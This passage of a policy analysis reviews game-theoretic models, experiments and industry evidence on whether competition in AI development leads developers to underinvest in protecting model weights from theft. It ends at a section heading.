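|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 60% | 47% | 75% |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.33 | 70% | 40% | 76% |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 79% | 26% | 78% |

A two-to-one lead makes the winner only slightly more secure, because the follower still wins four times in ten and has cut its security spending. A ten-to-one lead makes the winner much more secure. But if the second-best model is also worth stealing, a larger lead brings no security benefit, because the follower's cuts cancel the leader's improvements.

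When theft harms the winner less, the two developers' security choices differ more in relative terms. At λ = 0.3, two equal developers each choose 0.06. If one is twice as fast as the other, it chooses 0.25 and the slower one chooses zero.

### When the follower takes the biggest risks

A follower that has a real chance of winning, but only if it cuts corners, may be the most dangerous participant. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper, models two states that learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait or try to use the technology. A more powerful version is more likely to win the contest, but also more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both states. A state that waits may learn to use the same version more safely.

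Stafford and colleagues find that the effect of a gap depends on enmity and on how capable the laggard is. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard has little hope of winning even by cutting corners, the laggard waits, and the risk of disaster is lower than if it caught up. In one example where enmity is 0.3, the laggard can stay out once its best version carries more than about a 17% risk of disaster per attempt. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it cuts corners to try to win, and the leader may take more risks in response. In that case, the risk of disaster falls if the laggard catches up.

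In the model, losing the race is less bad than a disaster, but for a developer it is usually worse than a theft. A capable follower therefore has even more reason to gamble with security than one risking a shared disaster. It would stop only if it had almost no chance of winning or gave up the race.

### Why a deal may need a middling gap

A leader might instead persuade the follower to leave the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), another preliminary paper, studies a bargain modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nuclear states share civilian technology with countries that promise not to build weapons. In the AI version, the leading state shares some of its older discoveries and the lagging state stops its own research.

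Each state in the model starts with a stock of knowledge and can pay to do research in each period. A discovery brings ordinary benefits and may also be the decisive breakthrough that ends the race. Research sometimes causes an accident that hurts both states. Under the deal, the leader gives the other state one older discovery whenever it makes a new one, so the gap stays the same. If either state breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

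Whether the deal holds depends on how much ordinary discoveries are worth:

- If they are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind stops research. A large gap therefore prevents a race, with or without a deal.
- If they are worth a moderate amount, the laggard would keep researching however far behind it was. When the decisive breakthrough also matters a great deal, only a gap of middling size may prevent a race.
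- If they are worth too much, no gap prevents a race.

The middle case arises because the laggard has a good chance of overtaking the leader when the gap is small and won't give that up, while the leader will probably win anyway when the gap is large and sees little reason to share. Stafford and Trager's result also requires discoveries to be frequent and individually unlikely to be decisive. They derived these conditions partly by computing examples, so the conditions are sufficient, but other combinations might produce the same result.

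In one example, research costs a state 1 per period and has a 40% chance of yielding a discovery. Each discovery is worth 0.9 per period in total and has a 10% chance of being the decisive breakthrough, after which the winner gains 1 per period and the loser loses 4. The trailing state prefers to race when the gap is one discovery, both states prefer the deal when it is two, and the leader refuses to share when it is three or more.

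Paying the laggard money wouldn't work as well as sharing knowledge with it. If the leader paid in instalments, it would stop paying once it was too far ahead for the laggard to threaten it. If it paid everything at the start, the laggard could take the money and keep racing. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to punish a leader that cheats.

Such a deal would give the leader time to secure its systems, but it also depends on the leader's security. In the example with a gap of two, a spy who stole one of the leader's newer discoveries would reduce the gap to one, and the laggard would then prefer to race. Theft could also make a deal possible. If the gap were three, losing one discovery would reduce it to two, where both states are willing to cooperate.

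### What firms do when they are tied

The lead has a different effect in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms either race or pace themselves. Danger depends only on how far the leader is above the safety threshold, so a follower doesn't reduce it by slowing down. In the pacing equilibrium, the follower always races to catch up.

To see where pacing is possible, suppose that a firm's own development at full speed raises its profits by 30% a year, while its rival's reduces them by 20%. As in the earlier example, profits then grow by 10% a year when both race, and safety improves at half the firms' top speed. The model summarises the danger of racing as an effective hazard, the constant yearly risk that would make a permanent race exactly as valuable to the firms as the real, changing one. Let g be the speed of safety progress, a the effect of a firm's own development and b the effect of its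 rival's. The cut-offs between low, intermediate and high risk are (1 − g)(a − b) and (1 − g)a, which here are 5% and 15%:

- Below 5%, permanent pacing fails because either firm can guarantee itself at least the payoff from a joint race by racing, and this is worth more than pacing together.
- Between 5% and 15%, the firms may either race or pace. Both prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone.
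- Above 15%, constant racing fails. Slowing down costs a leader 15 percentage points of growth, and avoiding the danger is now worth more than that, even against a rival that never slows.

If safety progressed at 80% of the firms' top speed, the cut-offs would fall to 2% and 6%. More patient firms can also find pacing easier to sustain, because they care more about the higher risks later in a race.

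In the pacing equilibrium, tied firms below the safety threshold race until they reach it, then advance together at the speed of safety progress. If they are a little above the threshold, they both stop and wait. If they are far above it, they race, because they would give up too much growth by waiting and would be in danger the whole time.

A firm that is ahead faces a harder choice, because it loses its lead if it slows down. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in the intermediate region where the leader starts exactly at the safety threshold. If the leader expects its rival to pace after catching up, it lets the rival catch up. If it expects the rival to keep racing, it races too, because racing straight away yields a payoff of 0.3448, which is 1.5% more than the 0.3396 it would get by slowing down until the rival draws level.

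A bigger lead makes this worse. Suppose that the firms discount future profits at 15% a year, that the hazard is constant whenever the leader is above the threshold, and that the leader again starts at the threshold. Their formulas then give the largest lead at which the leader would still slow down, measured in years of development at full speed:

| Yearly hazard from racing | Largest lead at which the leader slows down |
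|---|---|
| 6% | 0.5 years |
| 10% | 2.7 years |
| 14% | 7.4 years |
| Above 15% | Any lead |

In the 2013 model, the leader gives up some of its lead to take precautions and still wins. In the model discussed here, a leader that slows down loses its whole lead, so a firm with a larger lead has more to lose. The results differ because the 2013 race ends while the leader is still ahead, whereas this race never ends and the follower always has time to catch up.

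Security work could cause a one-time delay or a permanent loss of speed. Six months of hardening before a decisive breakthrough might use up part of a lead, but a permanent loss of speed would eventually use up all of it. Pacing also depends on a disaster ending both firms' profits. A theft from the leader leaves the follower's business intact, so a follower that had caught up would have much less reason to hold back.

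### How people behave when they are behind

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested whether people take more risks when they are losing. Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338 of them, who played in pairs. Each person took the role of a company and chose Safe or Unsafe in every round. Safe moved the company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in that round, whatever the rival did.

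The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last. The company that was further ahead then won 100 points, worth £2. But before being paid, the winner could lose everything it had earned. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which it had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. With the 60% maximum, for example, a winner that had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything. The loser kept its earnings from the rounds.

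People chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum was 10% and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had announced in advance that they would compare the 60% and 90% groups, and they found no difference. They had also planned to check whether people who liked gambling in a separate task would choose Unsafe more often, but those people did not.

The results about the state of the race come from analyses that the researchers hadn't planned. The clearest result is that people copied their rivals. For a person who had just played Safe and would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time, an Unsafe move by the rival raised the chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%.

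The effect of a lead is weaker than the title suggests. After both players had chosen Safe, each additional step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26%, enough to lower a 50% chance to 43%. This estimate was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it wasn't significant when each person's first move was left out (p = 0.113). After a person had chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, a lead was associated with slightly more Unsafe play. A simpler analysis that ignored the players' previous choices found no clear effect of being ahead.

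The effect of a lead is hard to measure partly because players got ahead by choosing Unsafe. The leaders therefore included many people who were already inclined to take risks, which could hide a tendency for players to become more cautious once ahead. An experiment would have to give some players a head start at random to separate the effect of the lead from that inclination.

### Language models in the same race

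*Humans Are More Diverse* has language models play the same game and extends it to as many as five players. Seven models played two-player races against copies of themselves, producing 60 sets of choices per model. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5. It was 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, close to the human figure of 56%, and ranged from 73% to 83% for the three Gemini models.

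The researchers looked at rank in races with three to five players, using two of the smaller models. The next table shows how often each model chose Unsafe, based on 2,700 decisions per model made without personality instructions. A player tied for first counts as a leader.

| | Leader | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 85% | 87% |

GPT-5-nano became less careful when it was behind, as the theory predicts, but rank made little difference to GPT-5.4-nano. When the prompt described the company's executive as willing to take big risks, the pattern for GPT-5-nano reversed, and leaders chose Unsafe 63% of the time, compared with 50% for players in last place. The researchers suspect that players took the lead by choosing Unsafe, the same problem as in the human experiment.

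The instruction affected how the models played far more than the rank did. Across the models tested, changing the executive from the most cautious description to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points. It is also unclear how well models understand the game. In a separate test, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. These experiments are poor evidence about the companies that built the models, because they test how particular models respond to particular prompts.

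### From an "Unsafe" choice to a security budget

In the human experiment, as in the security models, players trade speed against a risk that falls only on the winner. The experiment can therefore show whether people give up speed to protect their own prize, and many don't, even when the risk is high. It also gives some support to the idea that carelessness spreads between competitors.

The game can't show how much a developer would spend on security. A winner that suffers a setback loses everything (λ = 1), whereas a winner whose weights are stolen might keep half its prize or more. The game also has no thief who chooses whom to attack and no victims outside the race. Players can switch between Safe and Unsafe every round, but a developer can't build an isolated network one month and recover the lost time the next.

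The people making the choices also differ. A participant playing for £2 decides alone in under two minutes, whereas executives, researchers, investors and security staff argue over a developer's security budget, and some of them may be personally liable if things go wrong. The way the choice is labelled is also a problem, because a company that skips hardening would probably describe this as launching on schedule. The experiments are useful for checking the direction of an effect, but they don't settle whether a larger lead makes a developer more or less secure.

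### A leader has more to steal

The models above leave out how a lead changes what thieves do. The leader's weights are usually the most valuable, so the leader may attract more attacks. When A is twice as fast as B, 39% of competent attempts on A succeed, compared with 50% when the two are level. If the lead increases attempts on A by more than about 28%, A will suffer more thefts than when the two were level, despite its better defences. A would probably respond by adding more security, which would reduce its lead.

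Thieves might prefer the follower, though. Attempts on B succeed 60% of the time. A thief who can make only one attempt should choose A only if A's model is worth at least 1.5 times as much to them as B's. If the two models are nearly equal, the follower's weaker security makes it the better target. A very large lead makes the leader's model harder to steal but also more valuable.

Theft may also eliminate the lead, since a rival that copies the leader's best model halfway through the race catches up immediately. A leader whose prize depends mostly on staying ahead therefore has a higher private loss from theft. Suppose λ is 0.8 for A and still 0.5 for B. A then raises its security from 0.61 to 0.78, and B raises its security from 0.40 to 0.46 because A has slowed down. A's chance of winning falls from 60% to 54%.

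This is a good argument for leaders to care about security, but it assumes they act before the first serious theft. In the version where the highest score always wins, a three-month lead lets a developer maintain a security level of 0.5 without losing the race. If a theft wipes out the lead, the developer has to give up all security to avoid losing, which makes the next theft easier.

### Not knowing who is ahead

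All of these calculations assume that developers know the size of the lead. Race models measure the lead as the gap in expected finishing dates, which may be hard to estimate by comparing released products. Fudenberg and Koh distinguish the capabilities a firm has deployed from those it has developed internally, which its rivals may not see until later. A developer could be behind in the products it sells but ahead in the model it is about to finish. Rankings of countries can also mislead because a country's best developer may be short of computing power or close to getting more.

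Mistaken beliefs about who is ahead can raise or lower security. Suppose two developers are level, but each believes its rival is twice as fast and that the rival knows it. Both will behave like followers and choose a security level of 0.40, so the chance of a theft from the winner rises from 50% to 60%. If each wrongly believes it is the leader, both will choose 0.61 and the chance falls to 39%. In this second case, each also has a higher expected payoff than if both knew the truth, because both choose more security, as they might if they had agreed to be careful.

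A leader that is unsure of its lead will tend to hold back on security. Suppose again that full security takes six months and the highest score always wins. The leader thinks its lead is equally likely to be three months or six, and it would lose half the prize if a theft occurred. If it plans for three months, it chooses a security level of 0.5 and always wins the race, so its expected payoff is 0.75 of the prize. If it plans for six months, it chooses full security but loses the race half the time, so its expected payoff is 0.50. It therefore chooses 0.5, even if its lead turns out to be six months, which would have been long enough for full security.

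## Can better security make the race more intense?

The earlier sections treated security as something developers give up in order to race. But security can also affect the race itself, because a winner that thieves can't rob has more to gain by winning. Posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, make this argument in roughly four steps:

- If thieves can copy the winner's weights, the winner won't stay ahead for long, so winning is worth less.
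- If the loser gets the copy, losing costs less too.
- Developers and states race because winning is better than losing, so both changes weaken the reason to race.
- Better security undoes both changes and restores the reason to race.

*Hot Take* compares two extremes. If anyone could steal any model, nobody could profit from training one, and AGI would arrive only if some wealthy group paid for it as philanthropy. If theft were impossible, whoever built AGI first could dominate everyone else. The real world lies in between, so each improvement in security should make racing a little more attractive. Another post calls this effect plausible but doesn't claim that securing weights does more harm than good overall. *Hot Take* deliberately leaves out misuse, and accepts that the case for security is much stronger for anyone worried mainly about that.

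The same author also mentions that OpenAI had just raised $40 billion, which doesn't fit this argument. States could almost certainly steal from the leading developers, so the argument implies that nobody should invest much in AGI. One explanation is that investors expect the winner to keep most of its prize, in the form of customers and data centres, even after a theft. In that case λ, the private loss from theft, is low, and better security would give developers little extra reason to race. Another explanation is that investors don't think about theft at all, in which case the threat of it isn't slowing anyone down.

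The argument also depends on who the thief is. Theft by a criminal gang may make winning less valuable, but it doesn't help the loser unless the gang sells the loser a copy.

### How much theft would it take to stop a race?

In RAND's two-country game, the winner gets A and the loser gets B. If one country accelerates while its rival holds back, the accelerating country gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and suffers damage c. Suppose A is 10, B is 2, x is 0.3 and c is 1. The gain is then 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, which is more than the damage, so both countries accelerate.

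Now suppose the loser can steal from the winner, and theft closes half the gap, so that the winner gets 8 and the loser 4. The gain from accelerating falls to 0.8, and mutual restraint becomes stable. Mutual restraint still isn't guaranteed, because a country does best to accelerate if it expects its rival to. It is stable only if theft closes at least three eighths of the gap.

If only one country secures its weights, both have more reason to race:

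| Who secures its weights | Gap between winning and losing, for each country | Gain from accelerating |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 | 0.8 |
| One country | 6 | 1.2 |
| Both | 8 | 1.6 |

In the middle row, the secure country gets 10 if it wins and 4 if it loses, because it can still steal from its rival. The insecure country gets 8 if it wins and 2 if it loses. The gap between winning and losing is 6 for both, so restraint is no longer stable for either country.

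In the example, each country expects a payoff of 6 with theft and mutual restraint, and 5 with full security and a race. But theft could also do other damage, for instance if the thief used the model recklessly. If that damage lowered each country's expected payoff by more than 1, both would be better off with full security, even though they would then race.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, analyse the belief that a state should race because AGI would let it dominate all others. They point out that losing would be much less frightening if the losers could catch up in time. They illustrate the belief with payoffs that only rank the outcomes. Each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a country that races alone gets 4 and its rival gets 0. If theft cut the lone racer's payoff below 3, mutual restraint would become stable. If theft also raised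 the rival's payoff above 2, a country would do better to hold back even if its rival raced.

A state that can't win the race or steal the leader's technology might also turn to force. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include preventive war among the risks of a race, especially if the leader can't credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate its rivals. Strong security could increase this risk by making theft, a less violent way to catch up, harder.

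However, securing the weights wouldn't restore the whole gap, because rivals have other ways to catch up. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) describes several. In 2017, Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Anthropic has reported distillation campaigns by three Chinese companies involving more than 16 million exchanges with its models. OpenAI said little about how it built o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, but the model's release in September 2024 showed that the approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later.

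Arbel and Tokson conclude that a lead in AI is too short-lived to justify a race, but they also quote American politicians and officials who want to win one anyway. The argument about security depends on how long the racers believe a lead would last. If they ignore the ways in which knowledge leaks, the possibility of theft won't slow them down, so better security won't make them race much harder.

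### If developers published everything

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan analyzes the limiting case where developers keep no capability research secret. They publish every finding immediately, so they all build on the same research and finish together. Extra research doesn't improve any developer's chance of winning, so developers no longer compete to finish first.

It also removes the hazard externality. With three developers, each contributes a third of the research that moves the shared frontier. If one developer does a little more research, it brings forward its own finishing date by a third as much as if all three did so, and it adds a third as much danger. Because both effects shrink by the same proportion, each developer makes the same comparison as an industry that sets one speed for everyone, and slows to the pace that a common rule would set. Each accepts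 another month's delay if this reduces the total hazard by at least 0.25%, compared with 8.3% in the race.

Gan gives three reasons why real releases fall short of this:

- Developers publish with a delay, which gives them a head start. At Gan's contest sensitivity, a three-month head start over two level rivals raises a developer's chance of winning from 33% to about 39%.
- They keep some research private, which gives them a reason to speed up again.
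- Published findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

Theft is even further from the ideal. A thief copies a model in secret, perhaps long after the developer trained it, and gives nothing back. The victim may not know it has lost its lead, in which case it has no reason to slow down. Gan's result also depends on the assumption that every developer loses its stake if a catastrophe happens. A criminal gang that steals a model may care much less about the industry's survival. The result therefore supports sharing research among developers under certain conditions, but gives little support to leaving the weights unprotected.

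### When rivals can't see each other stop

Security could also make a race more intense by hiding what developers are doing. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, agreed, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to achieve. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use these remarks to introduce a model of why such a pause is difficult.

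In this model, two firms advance at full speed until they stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. A disaster that ends both firms' profits can happen as long as either firm is still advancing.

If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the technology ends up between two limits. The lower limit is where a firm would stop if its rival had never started. The rival's progress never makes further progress less valuable to the firm, so competition can't make it stop earlier. The upper limit is where a firm would stop if its rival were level with it and about to stop too. At that point, a firm that stops knows its rival will see this and stop too, so neither goes further.

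A race can be very dangerous even with perfect information. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the risk of a disaster starts at 20% a year (taking their unit of time as a year) and grows with each year of development. If a firm's market share depends moderately on being ahead, their formulas put the lower and upper limits on when the firms stop at about 1.9 and 3.5 years. The chance of a disaster before then is 44% at the lower limit and 78% at the upper one.

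If news of a stop travels slowly, a firm that stops first loses ground to a rival that doesn't yet know, and the danger continues in the meantime. If the delay is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, and disaster is then certain. In another example, the threshold is an average delay of 15 years. It is this high because stopping together is worth about 8.5 times as much to each firm as racing forever. With shorter delays, the firms always stop eventually, but each would prefer to stop second. As the delay gets shorter, the amount by which they overshoot the upper limit shrinks roughly in proportion.

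Distrust is a bigger problem than delay. Suppose each firm fears that its rival may be a type that never stops racing. If the average delay is two years and each firm thinks its rival is equally likely to be rational or this type, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most about 4%. But if each firm thinks its rival has less than about a 9% chance of being rational, both race forever in every equilibrium.

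Faster news doesn't always help when trust is this low. Suppose each firm gives its rival an 8.3% chance of being rational:

- With an average delay of two and a half years, it is an equilibrium for rational firms to stop immediately.
- With a delay of one year, no firm ever stops. Waiting to see whether the rival has stopped now costs so little that each firm would rather wait, and the rival still responds too slowly for stopping first to pay.
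- With a delay of six months, a rational rival would follow quickly enough to make stopping first worthwhile if the rival would otherwise keep racing.

Secrecy also delays a rival's response in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, because each firm sees only what the other has deployed. With the growth rates and safety speed of the earlier example, and future profits discounted at 15% a year, the formulas give the longest gap between development and deployment at which both can keep pacing:

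| Yearly hazard from racing | Longest gap |
|---|---|
| 6% | 1.0 years |
| 10% | 5.8 years |
| 14% | 18 years |
| Above 15% | Any length |

Secrecy therefore does most damage when the danger is only just high enough for firms to consider pacing.

### Guarding the weights while showing progress

None of these results requires a rival to have the weights. In *Racing to Ruin*, a rival only needs to know whether the other firm has stopped, and in the pacing model, how far the other firm has got. A developer could keep its weights on an isolated network and still let outsiders confirm whether it is training a new model, how much computing power it is using, or how its unreleased models perform on tests. Gan similarly distinguishes publishing research from monitoring how much computing power goes to safety, since monitoring doesn't make any findings public.

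Countries have demonstrated nuclear weapons without handing over a bomb or its design. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952 and the Soviet Union in 1953. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite these tests as cases where states may want to show what they can do to deter potential rivals.

Showing progress can calm a race or intensify it, depending on what rivals learn. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with several historical cases:

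- *A large gap that rivals can see.* Argentina and Brazil could have built nuclear weapons but were so far behind the nuclear powers that a race would have been futile.
- *A large gap that rivals have to guess.* In the 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, hoping the United States would give up. The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the country built missiles rapidly. By 1961 it had 40, and the Soviet Union had 4.
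- *A small gap that rivals can see.* The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 led the United States to speed up its own satellite programme, and it launched a satellite four months later.
- *A small gap that rivals can't see.* South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret without prompting its rivals to start programmes of their own.

These cases fit the theory, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate it, and other explanations are possible. Argentina and Brazil, for example, also faced international pressure. The missile case involved building more of an existing weapon, whereas the model is about inventing a new one. Still, the cases show why full secrecy doesn't reliably make a race less intense. A developer that can't see its rival's progress may overestimate it. Albert Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany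 would fail to build one.

Disclosure can also help a rival directly. A test score can show that a new method works, as the release of o1 did, even if the developer keeps the method secret. Reporting that a training run has stopped reveals much less than reporting what the finished model can do. A deal could also let the leader share some discoveries and guard others. In Stafford and Trager's pact, the laggard gives up one kind of technology in exchange for other technical discoveries from the leader.

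Outsiders have to check such reports, which is difficult in practice. An inspector with access to a developer's systems might leak something, but one who sees only what the developer chooses to show may miss a secret project. Developers could limit the risk of leaks by letting inspectors run approved tests through restricted interfaces, without allowing them to copy anything. Finding secret projects is harder, because a developer might train a model at a site that the inspectors don't know about.

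### Is theft a useful brake?

Even if the threat of theft slows the race, an actual theft gives the model to someone who may be less careful than the developer. Suppose the winner of a slow race would run its model with a 5% risk of disaster, a thief would run a copy with a 20% risk, and there is a 50% chance of theft. The total risk is then 14.5%. If security prevented theft but made the race more intense, the winner's own risk would have to rise from 5% to 14.5% for the secure race to be as dangerous. The case for security would be stronger if several thieves got copies, and weaker if the thief were as careful as the developer.

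Theft can also lead a state that was waiting to start taking risks. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a moderately hostile laggard waits until it catches up before it cuts corners on safety, and it could catch up by stealing the leader's AI model. A capable and very hostile laggard cuts corners even while it is behind, so in that case theft might lower the risk of disaster. But stolen weights don't include everything the leader knows about running the model safely, and the laggard may have to learn the rest for itself.

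A second objection to relying on theft is that a secure leader has room to slow down, and a thief who removes the lead also removes that room. But the leader may not want to slow down, and in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model a larger lead can make it less willing to. Security may therefore have to be combined with other incentives or rules to get the leader to slow down.

Security matters even more during a pause, because the model can still be stolen while the developer waits. If a thief has a 10% chance each month of copying the weights, the chance of theft during a six-month pause is 47%. The thief could then use or improve the model while its developer was still paused. A developer that expects this has less reason to pause. Its rivals also have less reason to pause, because they may fear that the thief will overtake them.

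An extension of *Racing to Ruin* gives another reason why weak security might prolong a race. In the main model, the danger ends when both firms stop. In the extension, the technology they have already built remains dangerous, as an unprotected model would. A firm then stops only if the growth in profit from going further is no greater than

added danger ÷ (discount rate + existing danger).

Suppose another year of development would raise profits by 20% and the yearly danger by 4 percentage points. The discount rate is 10%, and the existing danger is 5% a year. The formula gives 4/15, or 27%, which is more than the 20% gain, so the firm stops. If weak security adds 15 percentage points to the existing danger, the result falls to 4/30, or 13%, which is less than the gain, so the firm continues. Fudenberg and Koh describe this as having "nothing left to lose", since a firm that already expects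 a disaster has little future profit to protect. The effect applies only to thefts that could end both firms' profits, for instance if an attack with the stolen model led governments to shut down the industry. A theft that only took some of the winner's customers would make the prize smaller, as the forum posts assume.

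## How much speed does security cost, and how have developers acted?

Most of the calculations above set k, which measures how much security slows a developer, at 0.8. That number is invented, and the results depend heavily on it. The table shows the security level that each of three equal developers chooses in the small security model for other values of k.

| Speed cost k | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.8 |
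|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 0.6 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.4 | 0.57 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At λ = 0.5, cutting k from 0.8 to 0.6 raises security from 0.35 to 0.60. Removing one of the three competitors instead would raise it only to 0.50. Developers choose full security when k is at most λ/(λ + M), where M is 1 − 1/n. At λ = 0.5, this cut-off is 0.43 with three developers and 0.33 with a very large number of developers. So if full security slowed developers by less than a third, those with half the prize at stake would choose it however many rivals they had.

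Two things weaken this result. If the last steps of security slow a developer more than the first ones, with speed equal to 1 − ks², the cut-off for three developers falls from 0.43 to 0.27. And even when security slows developers only a little, they have little reason to choose it if thieves barely hurt them. At λ = 0.1, three developers choose no security at all even if k is only 0.2.

### Cheaper security and cheaper chips

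Suppose a new technique halves k from 0.8 to 0.4, but only one of the three developers has it. At λ = 0.5, that developer raises its security from 0.35 to the maximum, while its rivals stay at about 0.36. Its chance of winning drops from 33% to 30% because it now gives up more speed in total, but its expected payoff rises from 0.23 to 0.30. The chance that a thief robs the winner falls from 65% to 45%. If all three had the technique, that chance would fall to zero.

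Making everything cheaper is different from making security cheaper. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of the total performance. The model has three important quantities:

- α is how strongly safety responds to the computing power a developer spends on it.
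- β is how strongly performance responds.
- θ is how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance rises.

If a developer multiplies its spending on both by c, the odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of c^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5 and the odds start at 4 to 1 (an 80% chance of safety), doubling both kinds of spending raises that chance to 83% when θ is 0.5 and lowers it to 77% when θ is 1.5. When identical developers compete, Jensen and colleagues find that cheaper computing power reduces safety if θ is above α/β and increases it if θ is below. They checked this by solving the model numerically for many sets of values, but did not prove it.

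For security, θ may be high, because a more capable model attracts more skilled thieves. α may be low, because guarding weights depends more on people, buildings and restrictions than on chips. If α were close to zero, cheaper chips would reduce security at almost any positive θ, because developers would put the savings into performance and the better model would be harder to protect.

Jensen and colleagues also consider a discount for a single developer. A modest discount can make the race more dangerous, but a very large one makes it almost perfectly safe, because the others can no longer compete and the favoured developer can spend freely on safety. This result holds only if the favoured developer gains nothing from extra performance once it is sure to win. A government that wanted to protect weights would therefore take less risk by paying for one developer's vaults and secure hardware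 than by giving it cheap computing power and hoping it spends some of the savings on security.

### What anyone knows about k

No developer appears to have published an estimate of k. RAND describes the sacrifices that SL4 and SL5 require but doesn't convert them into a percentage of lost speed. The few available figures on time, money and staff each measure part of the burden.

Most time estimates concern how long it takes to get ready for SL5. In the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish cited RAND's interim report for the view that the research and development alone might take up to five years. According to AI Lab Watch, a blog that follows developers' safety policies, getting ready in less than about two years would probably be prohibitively expensive, though this is based on impressions from conversations with security specialists. The think tank IFP proposes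 a two-to-three-year government-led effort to give developers the option of SL5.

Security that takes years to prepare may delay a developer by much less. Researchers can keep training models while builders put up a shielded data centre, and they lose speed only when they have to work inside it. In a race where the highest score always wins, the size of the leader's lead limits how secure it can be. A three-month lead allows a security level of only 0.13 if the developer has to stop for two years to become fully secure, but 0.5 if it has prepared in advance and needs to stop for only six months.

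The main estimate of the financial cost is Ladish's guess that SL5 would take a third of a company's budget. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025 were $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion for computing. A third of the total would have been $4.2 billion, or about four fifths of what the company spent on everything except computing.

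Even a bill this large would imply a fairly low k. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, assumes that the pace of research varies with the square root of the computing power used for it, so halving that power reduces the pace to 71%. On that assumption, a developer that diverted a third of its research computing power to security would keep 82% of its speed, and k would be 0.18. Gan also calculates from one developer's 2026 accounts that at least 73% of its computing expenditure went on something other than serving paying customers. If that developer diverted a third of its whole computing budget to security, all of it from this 73%, research would keep about 74% of its speed, and k would be 0.26.

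Both values are below the cut-off of 0.43, so in the model, with three developers and λ = 0.5, the cost in money alone wouldn't stop anyone from choosing full security. If the race is holding security back, the reason must be friction: approvals, isolated networks, restricted access and waiting. AI Lab Watch likewise says that SL5 would be a heavy burden, mainly because it would slow development. Thiergart and colleagues address the same problem by calling for data-centre security standards optimised for productivity.

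### Anthropic's six weeks

The closest thing to an observed k is a delay at Anthropic. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company moved the start of pre-training for its next frontier model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said the company would use the time to protect model weights and improve alignment, meaning how reliably the models behave as the company intends. He called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead.

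Calculating k from a delay also requires knowing how much security the delay added, which nobody outside the company knows. Suppose the model takes seven and a half months instead of six, so the company works at 80% of its former speed, and suppose its security level was previously 0.5.

| Security level after the delay | Implied k | What three developers would choose at that k (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
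| 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| 0.90 | 0.40 | 1 |

The same six-week delay is compatible with a race that nearly eliminates security and with one that doesn't harm it at all. The true loss of speed may also have been smaller than the table assumes. According to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*, smaller research projects continued during the delay, and part of the delay was for alignment. But Amodei said he would extend the delay if the company's progress by January didn't satisfy him.

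Anthropic may soon be able to measure k much better by comparing how many experiments a team completes before and after it moves to a more restricted computing environment. The company has set up highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more of its research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets. Guarding these secrets will probably slow researchers more than guarding the weights does, because RAND finds that the secrets are spread across code, documents and people's expertise.

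### What developers promised

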